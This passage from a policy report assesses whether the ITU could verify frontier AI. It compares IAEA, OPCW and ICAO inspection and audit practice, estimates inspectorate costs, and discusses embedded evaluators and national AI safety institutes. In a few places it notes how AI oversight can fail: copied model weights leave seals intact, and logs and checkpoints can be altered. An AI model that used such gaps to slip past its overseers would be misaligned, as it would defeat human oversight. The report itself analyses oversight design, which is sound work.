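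The number of IAEA inspectors is uncertain. An older IAEA brochure gives around 275, and heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which works out at between 40 and 51 days each on those headcounts. An AI inspectorate should therefore expect its staff to spend most of their time preparing for visits and analysing what they collect.

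The OPCW's budget decision records the members' expectation that there will be "an adequate number" of inspectors, but it gives no figure. The 210 industry inspections for 2026 are fewer than the 241 a year that were standard before the pandemic, as India complained in its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The approved figure for 2027 is 241 again.

Dividing the verification budgets by the number of inspections gives about EUR 57,000 per IAEA field verification and EUR 158,000 per OPCW industry inspection. The OPCW figure is too high because the same budget also pays for checks on weapons. Both figures include laboratory work and other support as well as the visit.

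The IAEA and the OPCW have budget problems similar to the ITU's. The IAEA's members agreed to keep its regular budget for 2026 at the 2025 level, without adjusting for inflation, which cut EUR 51 million from the secretariat's original two-year proposal. In November 2025, 32 states were behind on their contributions to the OPCW.

The IAEA does not use voluntary contributions to pay inspectors' salaries, according to WTTL, a trade newsletter reporting on a study by the US Government Accountability Office. The regular budget therefore limits how many inspectors it can employ, but donors cannot finance the people who inspect them. Donors do support the tools. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 17 top-priority capabilities for which the safeguards department needs outside help, including better surveillance cameras and more laboratory capacity. Twenty-three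 countries and the European Commission run support programmes for the department. It is also exploring a fund that would use contributions from companies to pay for innovation projects.

The ITU could copy this division, paying for inspectors with assessed contributions and for equipment with gifts. It might also follow the example of the OPCW, whose members reimburse the cost of inspecting their own chemical weapons and former weapons factories. These reimbursements were budgeted at only EUR 248,000 for 2026, but they are a precedent for charging the government whose sites need inspection.

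### How well the analogy fits

Like nuclear technology, frontier AI has physical requirements that are difficult to hide, because training a model takes large numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. But uranium and plutonium are dangerous in themselves, whereas chips are only the machinery used to make AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the IAEA's methods individually, which makes more sense than asking whether the world needs "an IAEA for AI". The table lists the IAEA's numbers for 2025, from *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (Xinhua, 2026), and a likely use for each method in AI.

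| IAEA method | Use in nuclear inspection | Use in AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| More than 24,000 seals verified | Show whether anyone has opened a container | Could show whether anyone has opened a server, but its software can change while it stays shut |
| Nearly 1,400 cameras | Show whether anyone has moved material | Could show that chips stayed in place, not what they computed |
| Nearly 1,000 samples | Can reveal undeclared nuclear work | Checkpoints and logs are the nearest equivalent, and a company can alter them |
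| More than 2,800 satellite images | Help find new or changed sites | Could do the same for data centres |

Models are also much easier to steal or hide than plutonium. Stealing plutonium reduces the amount in the store, but a thief can copy Meridian and leave the original in place. Inspectors could therefore find no missing chips or broken seals and still overlook the theft.

The chemical industry is the better comparison in one respect, because chemical companies, like AI developers, make ordinary commercial products and have trade secrets to protect. OPCW inspectors have to work around both. When they take samples off site, at least two laboratories analyse them independently, which gives a suspicious government some reason to accept the result. AI inspectors could give the same checkpoint to two laboratories if the developer trusted both.

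Few sites would keep the cost down. Suppose that a treaty covered 50 data centres and 12 developers, and that teams of four visited each data centre twice a year and each developer four times. If each data-centre visit took ten working days per person and each developer visit 15, including preparation and reports, the work would come to 6,880 days. That is 35 inspectors at 200 days a year. With 17 support staff, the annual cost would look like this:

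| Item | CHF million a year |
|---|---:|
| 52 staff at CHF 200,000 each | 10.4 |
| General services at 23.7% of staff costs | 2.5 |
| Travel at CHF 4,000 per person per visit | 2.4 |
| Equipment and secure storage (a guess) | 3.0 |
| **Total, rounded** | **18.2** |

This is 11% of the ITU's adopted budget for 2026, or about CHF 123,000 for each of the 148 visits. That seems plausible, since it falls between the figures for nuclear inspectors (roughly CHF 53,000) and chemical inspectors (roughly CHF 147,000). But if states lowered the threshold so that 2,000 data centres fell under the treaty, the inspectorate would need 800 people for the data-centre visits alone, more than twice the IAEA's 350.

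The cost rises further because models can change in minutes. Two visits a year leave long gaps, which the IAEA covers with cameras and seals. Data centres would need inspectors on site during those gaps until engineers have a trustworthy device that records what chips are doing. Keeping one inspector on duty at all times takes about 5.5 full-time employees (8,760 hours in a year divided by 1,600). For 50 data centres, that makes about 274 people, as many as the IAEA's older figure for the whole world, and staff costs alone would be CHF 55 million a year. States would be wise to pay for the device before paying for constant on-site inspection.

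Money and staff are also useless if inspectors can't enter a site. The IAEA's Director General told its board in June 2026 that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran in February (IAEA, 2026). An AI inspectorate would likewise depend on the governments that control the data centres to let it in.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, an arrangement close to permanent inspection, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Tom's Guide reported that the "embedded" evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, which would show them more of its internal deployment than an outside tester can see.

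By mid-October little of this was in place. Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. OpenAI was still finalizing contracts, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The leading American developers had also signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described the document's steps as voluntary.

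Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, though it was also discussing pilot projects with non-profits that would use their own money. Accenture has another interest in keeping Anthropic happy, because the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The IAEA's rule on salaries would not allow Accenture's arrangement even without the joint business.

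It was unclear who the evaluators would report to. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports but would remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

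The companies have reason to worry, as would an ITU inspectorate, that evaluators, like study group volunteers, could take what they learned to a competitor. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The bar on simultaneous work seems reasonable, but observation could easily discourage staff from speaking openly, and that openness is much of the reason for placing evaluators on site.

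Employees may already be cautious about talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that account. A treaty could make it illegal to punish employees for answering an inspector's questions. A private contract between a developer and an evaluator is unlikely to protect them as well.

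Embedded evaluators could still help an international inspectorate by showing which records are worth reading and how long it takes a newcomer to understand a developer's systems. Some of them might also later want to work as inspectors. But the evaluators' reports would be poor evidence for other governments as long as the developer chose and paid the evaluators and could withhold parts of their findings.

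### The closest practices in the ITU

The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* calls verification foundational to AI governance, as a way to confirm independently whether parties are keeping their commitments. The secretariat comes closest to inspection in its work on radio.

Under the Radio Regulations, the Radiocommunication Bureau asks the responsible government to explain if reliable information suggests that a registered frequency is not in use, or that its user is not following the registered details. The government can lose its entry in the register if its answer is unsatisfactory. The regulations also set up an international monitoring system, in which governments run stations to measure radio signals and share the results. The Bureau's staff work with the reports.

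Both procedures involve comparing a declaration with outside evidence. Staff with this experience would know how to question a government about an AI data centre that appeared in satellite images but not in the registry. The ITU could therefore extend an existing function if states wanted it to collect such evidence, write to governments and publish unresolved discrepancies. Its staff would already be familiar with the diplomacy but would need to learn about chips and data centres.

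Visiting a developer would be a new function for the ITU. A monitoring station can pick up a radio signal with a suitable antenna and without the transmitter owner's permission, but nobody can observe Meridian's training records or internal use from across a border. The Bureau's procedures give its staff no experience of searching a company's premises, interviewing its employees under legal protection or keeping one member state's industrial secrets from the other 193. The ITU would have to build an inspectorate for that work. It has not begun to hire the staff, and states have not granted it the necessary rights of entry.

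## Ways to supply the missing capacity

The ITU could leave testing to national institutes, audit governments instead of companies, borrow experts from its members, or raise the money to hire its own. Governments have tried each of these, mostly in fields other than AI, so there is some evidence of what they cost and where they fail.

### Leaving the tests to national institutes

Under delegation, the ITU would keep records and convene meetings while national institutes tested the models. Many of these institutes already cooperate through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, set up in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

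After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits the work, because members compare and improve their test methods but do not jointly decide whether a model is safe to release.

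Their first joint test took place in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, on public benchmarks of school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. Even these simple, public questions needed close coordination. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the teams met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, so they could discuss how those choices had affected the results.

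Two larger exercises followed. One covered how well models keep to safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists every member except the United States as a participant. The other covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

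The members had completed their first guidance on good practice by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep logs. An ITU official could use it as a checklist when reviewing someone else's report on Meridian.

Under delegation, Meridian's developer might file an entry with the ITU, which would ask institutes in two countries to test the model. Each institute would arrange access with the developer under its own national rules, then send the ITU its findings and as much of the record as it is allowed to share. ITU staff would compare the reports, ask about any differences and publish a summary. The secretariat would need people who can judge test results but no laboratory, and it would never hold a copy of Meridian.

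The institutes can arguably do most of this without the ITU, because they already have a coordinator, a method and relationships with developers. The ITU could add a connection to the governments outside the network.

### Governments outside the network

Counting all the EU's members, the network represents 35 of the ITU's 194 member states. The other 159 include China, India and Brazil.

According to AISI, Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but should withhold details such as test data on biological weapons and ways around safeguards. Withholding them is sensible because publishing them could help criminals, but a government without its own testers would then have to take the most worrying findings on trust. The ITU could offer to read the full records on behalf of many such governments, if the institutes agreed to share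 them.

Some governments, such as China's, may have their own testers but distrust a rival's. The ITU could ask a Chinese and an American laboratory to test the same model separately. This could work well for open-weight models, which both laboratories can download. It would probably fail for an unreleased model, because neither government would want the other's experts to examine its companies' newest work.

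Accreditation might help a little. National accreditation bodies, which vouch for laboratories and certifiers, recognize one another's work through international arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, counts membership of such an arrangement as one sign that a country can work across borders on AI, along with joint investigations and agreements between regulators. The ITU could publish results only from accredited laboratories, so that it would not have to vet the laboratories itself. But an accreditor mostly checks a laboratory's competence and procedures. It could not easily tell whether the testers had tried hard enough to break Meridian's safeguards, or whether their government had asked them to leave something out.

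### How aviation auditors examine states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits whether governments properly supervise their airlines, airports and aircraft. It launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999 and had audited 187 states by the end of 2024, according to ICAO (2025).

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results* describes how ICAO audits governments. Auditors work through standard "protocol questions", each based on the aviation treaty, its technical standards or related guidance. If a government cannot produce enough evidence on a question, the auditors issue a finding and its score falls. The government has 45 days to comment on the draft audit report. It then submits a plan to correct the faults, and ICAO later checks the corrections on paper or in person.

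The questions cover eight "critical elements" of oversight. All eight could apply to AI:

| Critical element in aviation | What an AI auditor might ask |
|---|---|
| Primary law | Can the regulator see models, data centres and records? |
| Specific regulations | Do the rules say which models need testing, and when? |
| State agencies and their functions | Does a named regulator have enough money and protection from conflicts of interest? |
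| Qualified technical staff | Can its staff understand a test report on Meridian? |
| Guidance and tools | Does it have secure facilities and current test methods? |
| Licensing and approval | Did the developer meet the requirements before release? |
| Surveillance | Does the regulator check the model again after release? |
| Resolution of safety issues | What did the regulator do when testers got around the safeguards? |

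At the end of 2024, the average state met about 68% of the requirements. Average scores were lowest for resolving safety issues (57%), surveillance (63%) and qualified staff (63%). Governments evidently find it easier to pass laws than to enforce them, so an auditor who read only their AI laws would overestimate how well they oversee AI.

ICAO audited the United States and China in 2024, and both lend staff to the programme. The two governments that matter most for frontier AI therefore already let a UN agency examine how they regulate a strategic industry. ICAO also publishes awkward findings. At the end of 2024 it listed nine unresolved "significant safety concerns" in six states, including Russia.

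The programme is slow, however. ICAO carried out 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024. At 12 a year, a complete round of 187 states would take more than 15 years. ICAO fills the gaps with narrower audits, follow-up missions and information that governments enter online, and it chooses states partly by risk. Governments can also cause delays, and in a parallel programme on aviation security they asked to postpone about 30% of audits. ICAO now asks states to repay the costs of a late cancellation, and in serious cases it can demand documents and then declare a safety concern.

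### Certifying states for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying this pattern to AI. An International AI Organization would certify states, rather than companies or models, if their regulation of AI met agreed standards. National regulators might license the development of models above a set amount of training computation, the firms that train them, and large data centres. The paper gives possible thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for training and 1,000 chips for data centres.

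Certified states would enforce the scheme by refusing imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. If certification required states to write these restrictions into law, the restrictions would apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its own law first. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

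The scheme would do much to protect companies' secrets, because international staff would examine the national regulator rather than the company. An auditor examining the regulator responsible for Meridian would ask for its file on the model, find out who had tested it and see what happened after the testers reported a weakness. She would not need Meridian's weights or training code.

Auditing governments would also need fewer people than direct inspection. If the ITU audited 20 governments, those with frontier developers or very large data centres, once every two years, it would carry out ten audits a year. If each audit took a team of six people 50 working days, including preparation and follow-up, the work would total 3,000 days a year, enough for 15 auditors working 200 days each. At CHF 200,000 per auditor, plus 23.7% for general services and CHF 240,000 in total for travel, the audits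 would cost about CHF 4.0 million a year. This is less than a quarter of the estimate for inspecting developers and data centres directly, mainly because national regulators would do the inspecting.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organization they propose could monitor companies as a service for governments that have no AI regulator, while the home state kept the power to punish. Small states could then share one team of experts. But the ITU would have to hire that team, so this part of the proposal doesn't solve its shortage of testers and inspectors.

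The proposal's main weakness is political. A small country that lost its certificate would suffer and probably comply, but if the United States lost its certificate, other governments would have to choose between enforcing the rules and using American models. Most would keep the models, and an auditor would know this before writing the report.

The successes that Trager and colleagues cite are also hard to credit to audits. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in traffic, but ICAO's audits began only in 1999. ICAO attributes the improvement since then to several efforts, including the audits. The Financial Action Task Force reviews states in a similar way to fight money laundering, and the share of countries in compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That share measures adherence to the rules, and nobody knows how much less money criminals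 launder.

A more immediate difficulty is the lack of agreed standards to audit against. Aviation auditors can ask much the same questions in Peru and Poland because governments have agreed on detailed standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found nothing comparable for AI. Of the 17 jurisdictions it studied that define which models their rules cover, 15 rely on a written description or the type of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself together with a numerical threshold. An auditor would struggle to say whether two regulators that cover different models are equally strict.

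Nearly all the jurisdictions in the study deal with the same four functions in similar terms and draw on the same few international texts. A minimum standard could start from this overlap. The ITU's study groups could write it, but governments would have to accept it before anyone could audit against it.

A cheaper approach is to grade countries without visiting them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* relies on public searches to assess how well countries can enforce rules across borders. Two or three people could produce a similar assessment for the ITU every year. It would help auditors choose which countries to visit first, but they could not find out from public searches whether a regulator had read the file on Meridian.

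### Borrowing experts

Secondment is the loan of an employee to another organization, usually for a fixed period and often at the lender's expense. ICAO's audits depend on secondment. Eight states and the European Union's aviation safety agency lend staff for long periods, and 31 states, among them Botswana, Chad and Togo, have contributed experts for shorter ones. ICAO had 114 qualified auditors and specialists on its roster at the end of 2024. Candidates train on real missions, and ICAO offered 65 of these training places in three years.

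Secondment would let the ITU get around the UN pay scale. An evaluator on loan from AISI could keep her British salary while working in Geneva. If home institutes paid the salaries of the eight reviewers described in the testing section, the ITU's cost would fall from about CHF 2.6 million a year to about CHF 1.0 million. The ITU already has some staff on loan, so the administrative arrangements exist.

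The first problem would be finding enough staff to borrow. AISI could perhaps spare three or four people, but losing even one would strain the much smaller American centre. Most of the countries lending staff would be rich, at least at first, so the ITU would have to train people from elsewhere if it wanted a roster as varied as ICAO's.

The loyalty of seconded experts would be harder to deal with. They expect to return to their old employers, and their governments may ask what they have seen. The ITU could bar them from working on their own countries' models and put people from rival countries on each team. It should also refuse secondments from developers. These rules would do more to prevent biased findings than to prevent leaks, which is one reason to have seconded experts audit regulators before giving them access to an unreleased model.

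The aviation programme also shows the problems with relying on borrowed staff over the long term. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) reports that experienced staff are retiring and that a budget with zero nominal growth limits hiring. Its plans for 2026–2028 require spending 15% more on staff than current levels. ICAO looked into bringing back retired auditors, but none of the three due to retire between 2024 and 2026 was suitable.

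### What the costs mean for members

The ITU's assessed contributions come to about CHF 129.9 million a year, so a rise of 1% brings in about CHF 1.3 million. A unit that cost CHF 50 million a year would need a rise of about 38%. The table converts the estimates for each function in the same way:

| Function | Estimated cost, CHF million a year | Rise in assessed contributions | Extra payment by the United States, CHF million a year |
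|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deposit registry, staff only | 0.4 | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| Checked registry, 60 models | 2.3 | 1.8% | 0.20 |
| Team of eight to review test results | 2.6 | 2.0% | 0.22 |
| Audits of 20 governments | 4.0 | 3.1% | 0.34 |
| Testing unit, low estimate | 12.6 | 9.7% | 1.08 |
| Inspectorate | 18.2 | 14.0% | 1.56 |
| Testing unit, high estimate | 49.5 | 38.1% | 4.24 |

These percentages assume that companies and universities pay the same proportional increase as states. The increases would be larger if member states paid alone.

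The checked registry, the review team and the audits would together cost CHF 8.9 million a year. That is a rise of 6.9%, close to the lowest of the three increases the secretariat proposed in January 2025 and later dropped. A state in the lowest contribution class would pay about CHF 1,400 more a year.

If the contributory unit had kept pace with prices in Geneva, it would have brought in an extra CHF 54.6 million over 2028–2031, according to the ITU. That is CHF 13.7 million a year, slightly more than the low estimate for a testing unit. The secretariat would have spent the money on other things first, but members would hardly have noticed the increase if they had paid it in small steps since 2006.

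Assessed contributions are the most dependable source once members agree to them, but members may not agree, or may agree too late. The unit is very probably frozen through 2031, so contributions could not rise until 2032 unless states made a special arrangement.

### Fees on developers

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is a UN agency that gets most of its income from fees. Companies pay WIPO to file international patent applications because one filing keeps open their right to seek patents in many countries. WIPO estimated its income for 2024–2025 at CHF 972.6 million, according to the ITU, and proposed to spend CHF 857.3 million. The ITU's adopted budget for the same two years was about a third of WIPO's estimated income.

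Frontier developers could easily fund their own oversight through a fee. Split across ten models, the low estimate for a testing unit comes to CHF 1.26 million per model. That is about 2% of what Meridian's training run would have cost at CHF 2 per chip-hour (CHF 57.6 million for 28.8 million chip-hours). States with no AI industry would pay nothing, so they would have one less reason to vote against the fee.

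WIPO's success is still a poor guide. Its customers want what they are paying for, whereas a developer may see a test as a nuisance or a threat. Fees would be easier to collect if registration or testing gave companies something valuable, such as access to foreign markets under a scheme like the one Trager and colleagues propose. WIPO also has very many customers, whereas if ten developers paid equal fees, each would supply a tenth of the testing unit's income, a larger share than the United States pays of the ITU's regular budget.

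That dependence is the main risk, because a manager who might lose CHF 1.26 million if a developer moved its next model elsewhere would have a reason to be lenient. Governments could reduce the risk by setting the fee in a treaty, collecting it through their own regulators and charging it before the test, whatever the result. The unit would also need a reserve, because the number of new models will vary from year to year. The ITU's income from satellite filings has already fallen well short of budget.

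### A separate trust fund

A trust fund would keep contributions from willing governments separate from the regular budget and reserve them for oversight. It could start sooner than either of the other sources, because a few donors could pay for it without waiting for 194 states to accept a higher contributory unit. Five governments giving CHF 2.5 million a year each could cover the low estimate for a testing unit.

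Donors could also stop paying sooner. A government that disliked a report on one of its companies might decline to renew its gift, and other states might suspect it of privately threatening to do so. Most donors would probably be members of the network of institutes, so China could describe the fund as a Western project based in Geneva. Commitments of four years or more, with a limit on any one donor's share, would help.

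Funding meant to be temporary also tends to become permanent. ICAO acknowledges that its audit programmes have come to depend more on voluntary contributions. The World Health Organization is trying to reverse a similar trend. The ITU noted that obligatory contributions made up 16% of the WHO's budget in early 2025, and that the WHO hoped to raise their share to as much as 50% by 2030–2031.

A trust fund could cover the one-time costs of setting up a secure network and training the first staff. Fees could cover the computing for each test, since that cost rises with the number of models. Salaries should come from assessed contributions as soon as members allow it, because staff who judge developers and governments should not depend on either for next year's pay.

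### Time from founding to first results

New AI institutes have produced results quickly. Britain announced its institute in November 2023, and within a year it was testing Llama 3.1 405B with its American and Singaporean counterparts. The joint exercise took about two months. It was easy because the model was public and the questions were ready-made, so it is better evidence that institutes can start testing quickly than that they can quickly become good at it.

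The ITU has occasionally moved at a similar speed. Its focus group on health AI reported a first trial benchmarking run about 11 months after members set up the group, although outside volunteers did most of the technical work.

UN agencies take longer to change their permanent programmes. ICAO's members decided in autumn 2010 to replace periodic audits with continuous monitoring. The new system began in January 2013, after a transition that took two years even though ICAO already had auditors, a method and a mandate. Later changes have not been much faster. Of 42 recommendations on the programme that ICAO's members endorsed in 2022, staff had closed 27 by the end of 2024.

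The ITU's timetable depends mostly on funding. If the Council accepted a trust fund in 2027 and institutes lent the first staff, a small team could plausibly review its first test reports in late 2028. If supporters waited for the regular conference in 2030 and a higher contributory unit in 2032, the team would produce little before 2033, and Meridian would be obsolete by then.

### The case that capacity follows mandate

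An organization rarely hires people for a job that nobody has assigned to it. If an office has no role in oversight, evaluators have no posts to apply for, developers have no reason to open their systems to it, and governments do not fund it. On this view, the secretariat lacks testers because its mandate is modest, and the lack is little evidence of what it could become.

ICAO is the best evidence for this. States founded it in 1944, and for decades it set standards and helped governments apply them. It began monitoring states in 1999, when it launched the audits, and the roster, the protocol questions and the training courses came with that new task. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists both the ITU and ICAO as organizations that set standards or help states adopt them, but of the two, only ICAO is among its examples of bodies that monitor states. A defender can reply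 that ICAO would not have been among those examples before 1999 either.

AISI began without testers too. Britain gave it a task and a budget, and the specialists came.

Britain provided money along with the task, which the ITU's members often fail to do. The radio bureau has a clear legal duty to process satellite filings on time but still fell far behind. Recent world conferences also adopted resolutions without the money to carry them out. A mandate would probably give the ITU capacity if the same decision created the posts and specified who would pay the salaries. If members instead instructed the Secretary-General to test models within existing resources, a backlog would be more likely.

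Even with a funded mandate, the ITU would have difficulty finding qualified staff. ICAO could recruit from aviation regulators that had existed for decades in almost every country, but few people can test frontier models, and many of them work for the companies the ITU would have to examine.

### The case for a separate body

A new organization could avoid several of the ITU's difficulties. Its founders could set salaries high enough to attract evaluators, give countries with frontier developers more say on its board, and keep the membership small enough for states to trust one another with secrets. At the ITU, each of these changes would upset an existing arrangement among 194 states.

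Trager and colleagues doubt whether their proposed organization should belong to the UN. They argue that the great powers broadly agree that nuclear weapons should not spread and aircraft should not crash, but have diverging interests in AI. As alternatives, they suggest an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies. Their examples include ICANN, which manages the internet's domain name system, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Creating ICANN and the International Organization for Standardization did not require a treaty.

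They also expect a club of like-minded countries to be quicker to set up than a global regime. The network of institutes supports this, since three of its members had tested a model together by the month it launched. Those governments could not have got a joint test onto the ITU Council's agenda in that time.

It is less certain that a body with real powers could be set up quickly. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of their proposed organization within six months of a global summit. More than three years after they published the proposal, states have not created it. A new body would also need premises, legal immunities, financial rules and staff contracts, all of which the ITU already has. Its founders would have to negotiate these while they argued over who could join.

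A club would exclude most countries, at least at first. Trager and colleagues accept that this would weaken its legitimacy and make other states less likely to follow its standards. They suggest starting small and admitting more members later. China might prefer to found its own club, with separate tests and a separate list of approved models. The two clubs would then need somewhere to exchange records and complaints, and they could use the ITU because both would already have members there.
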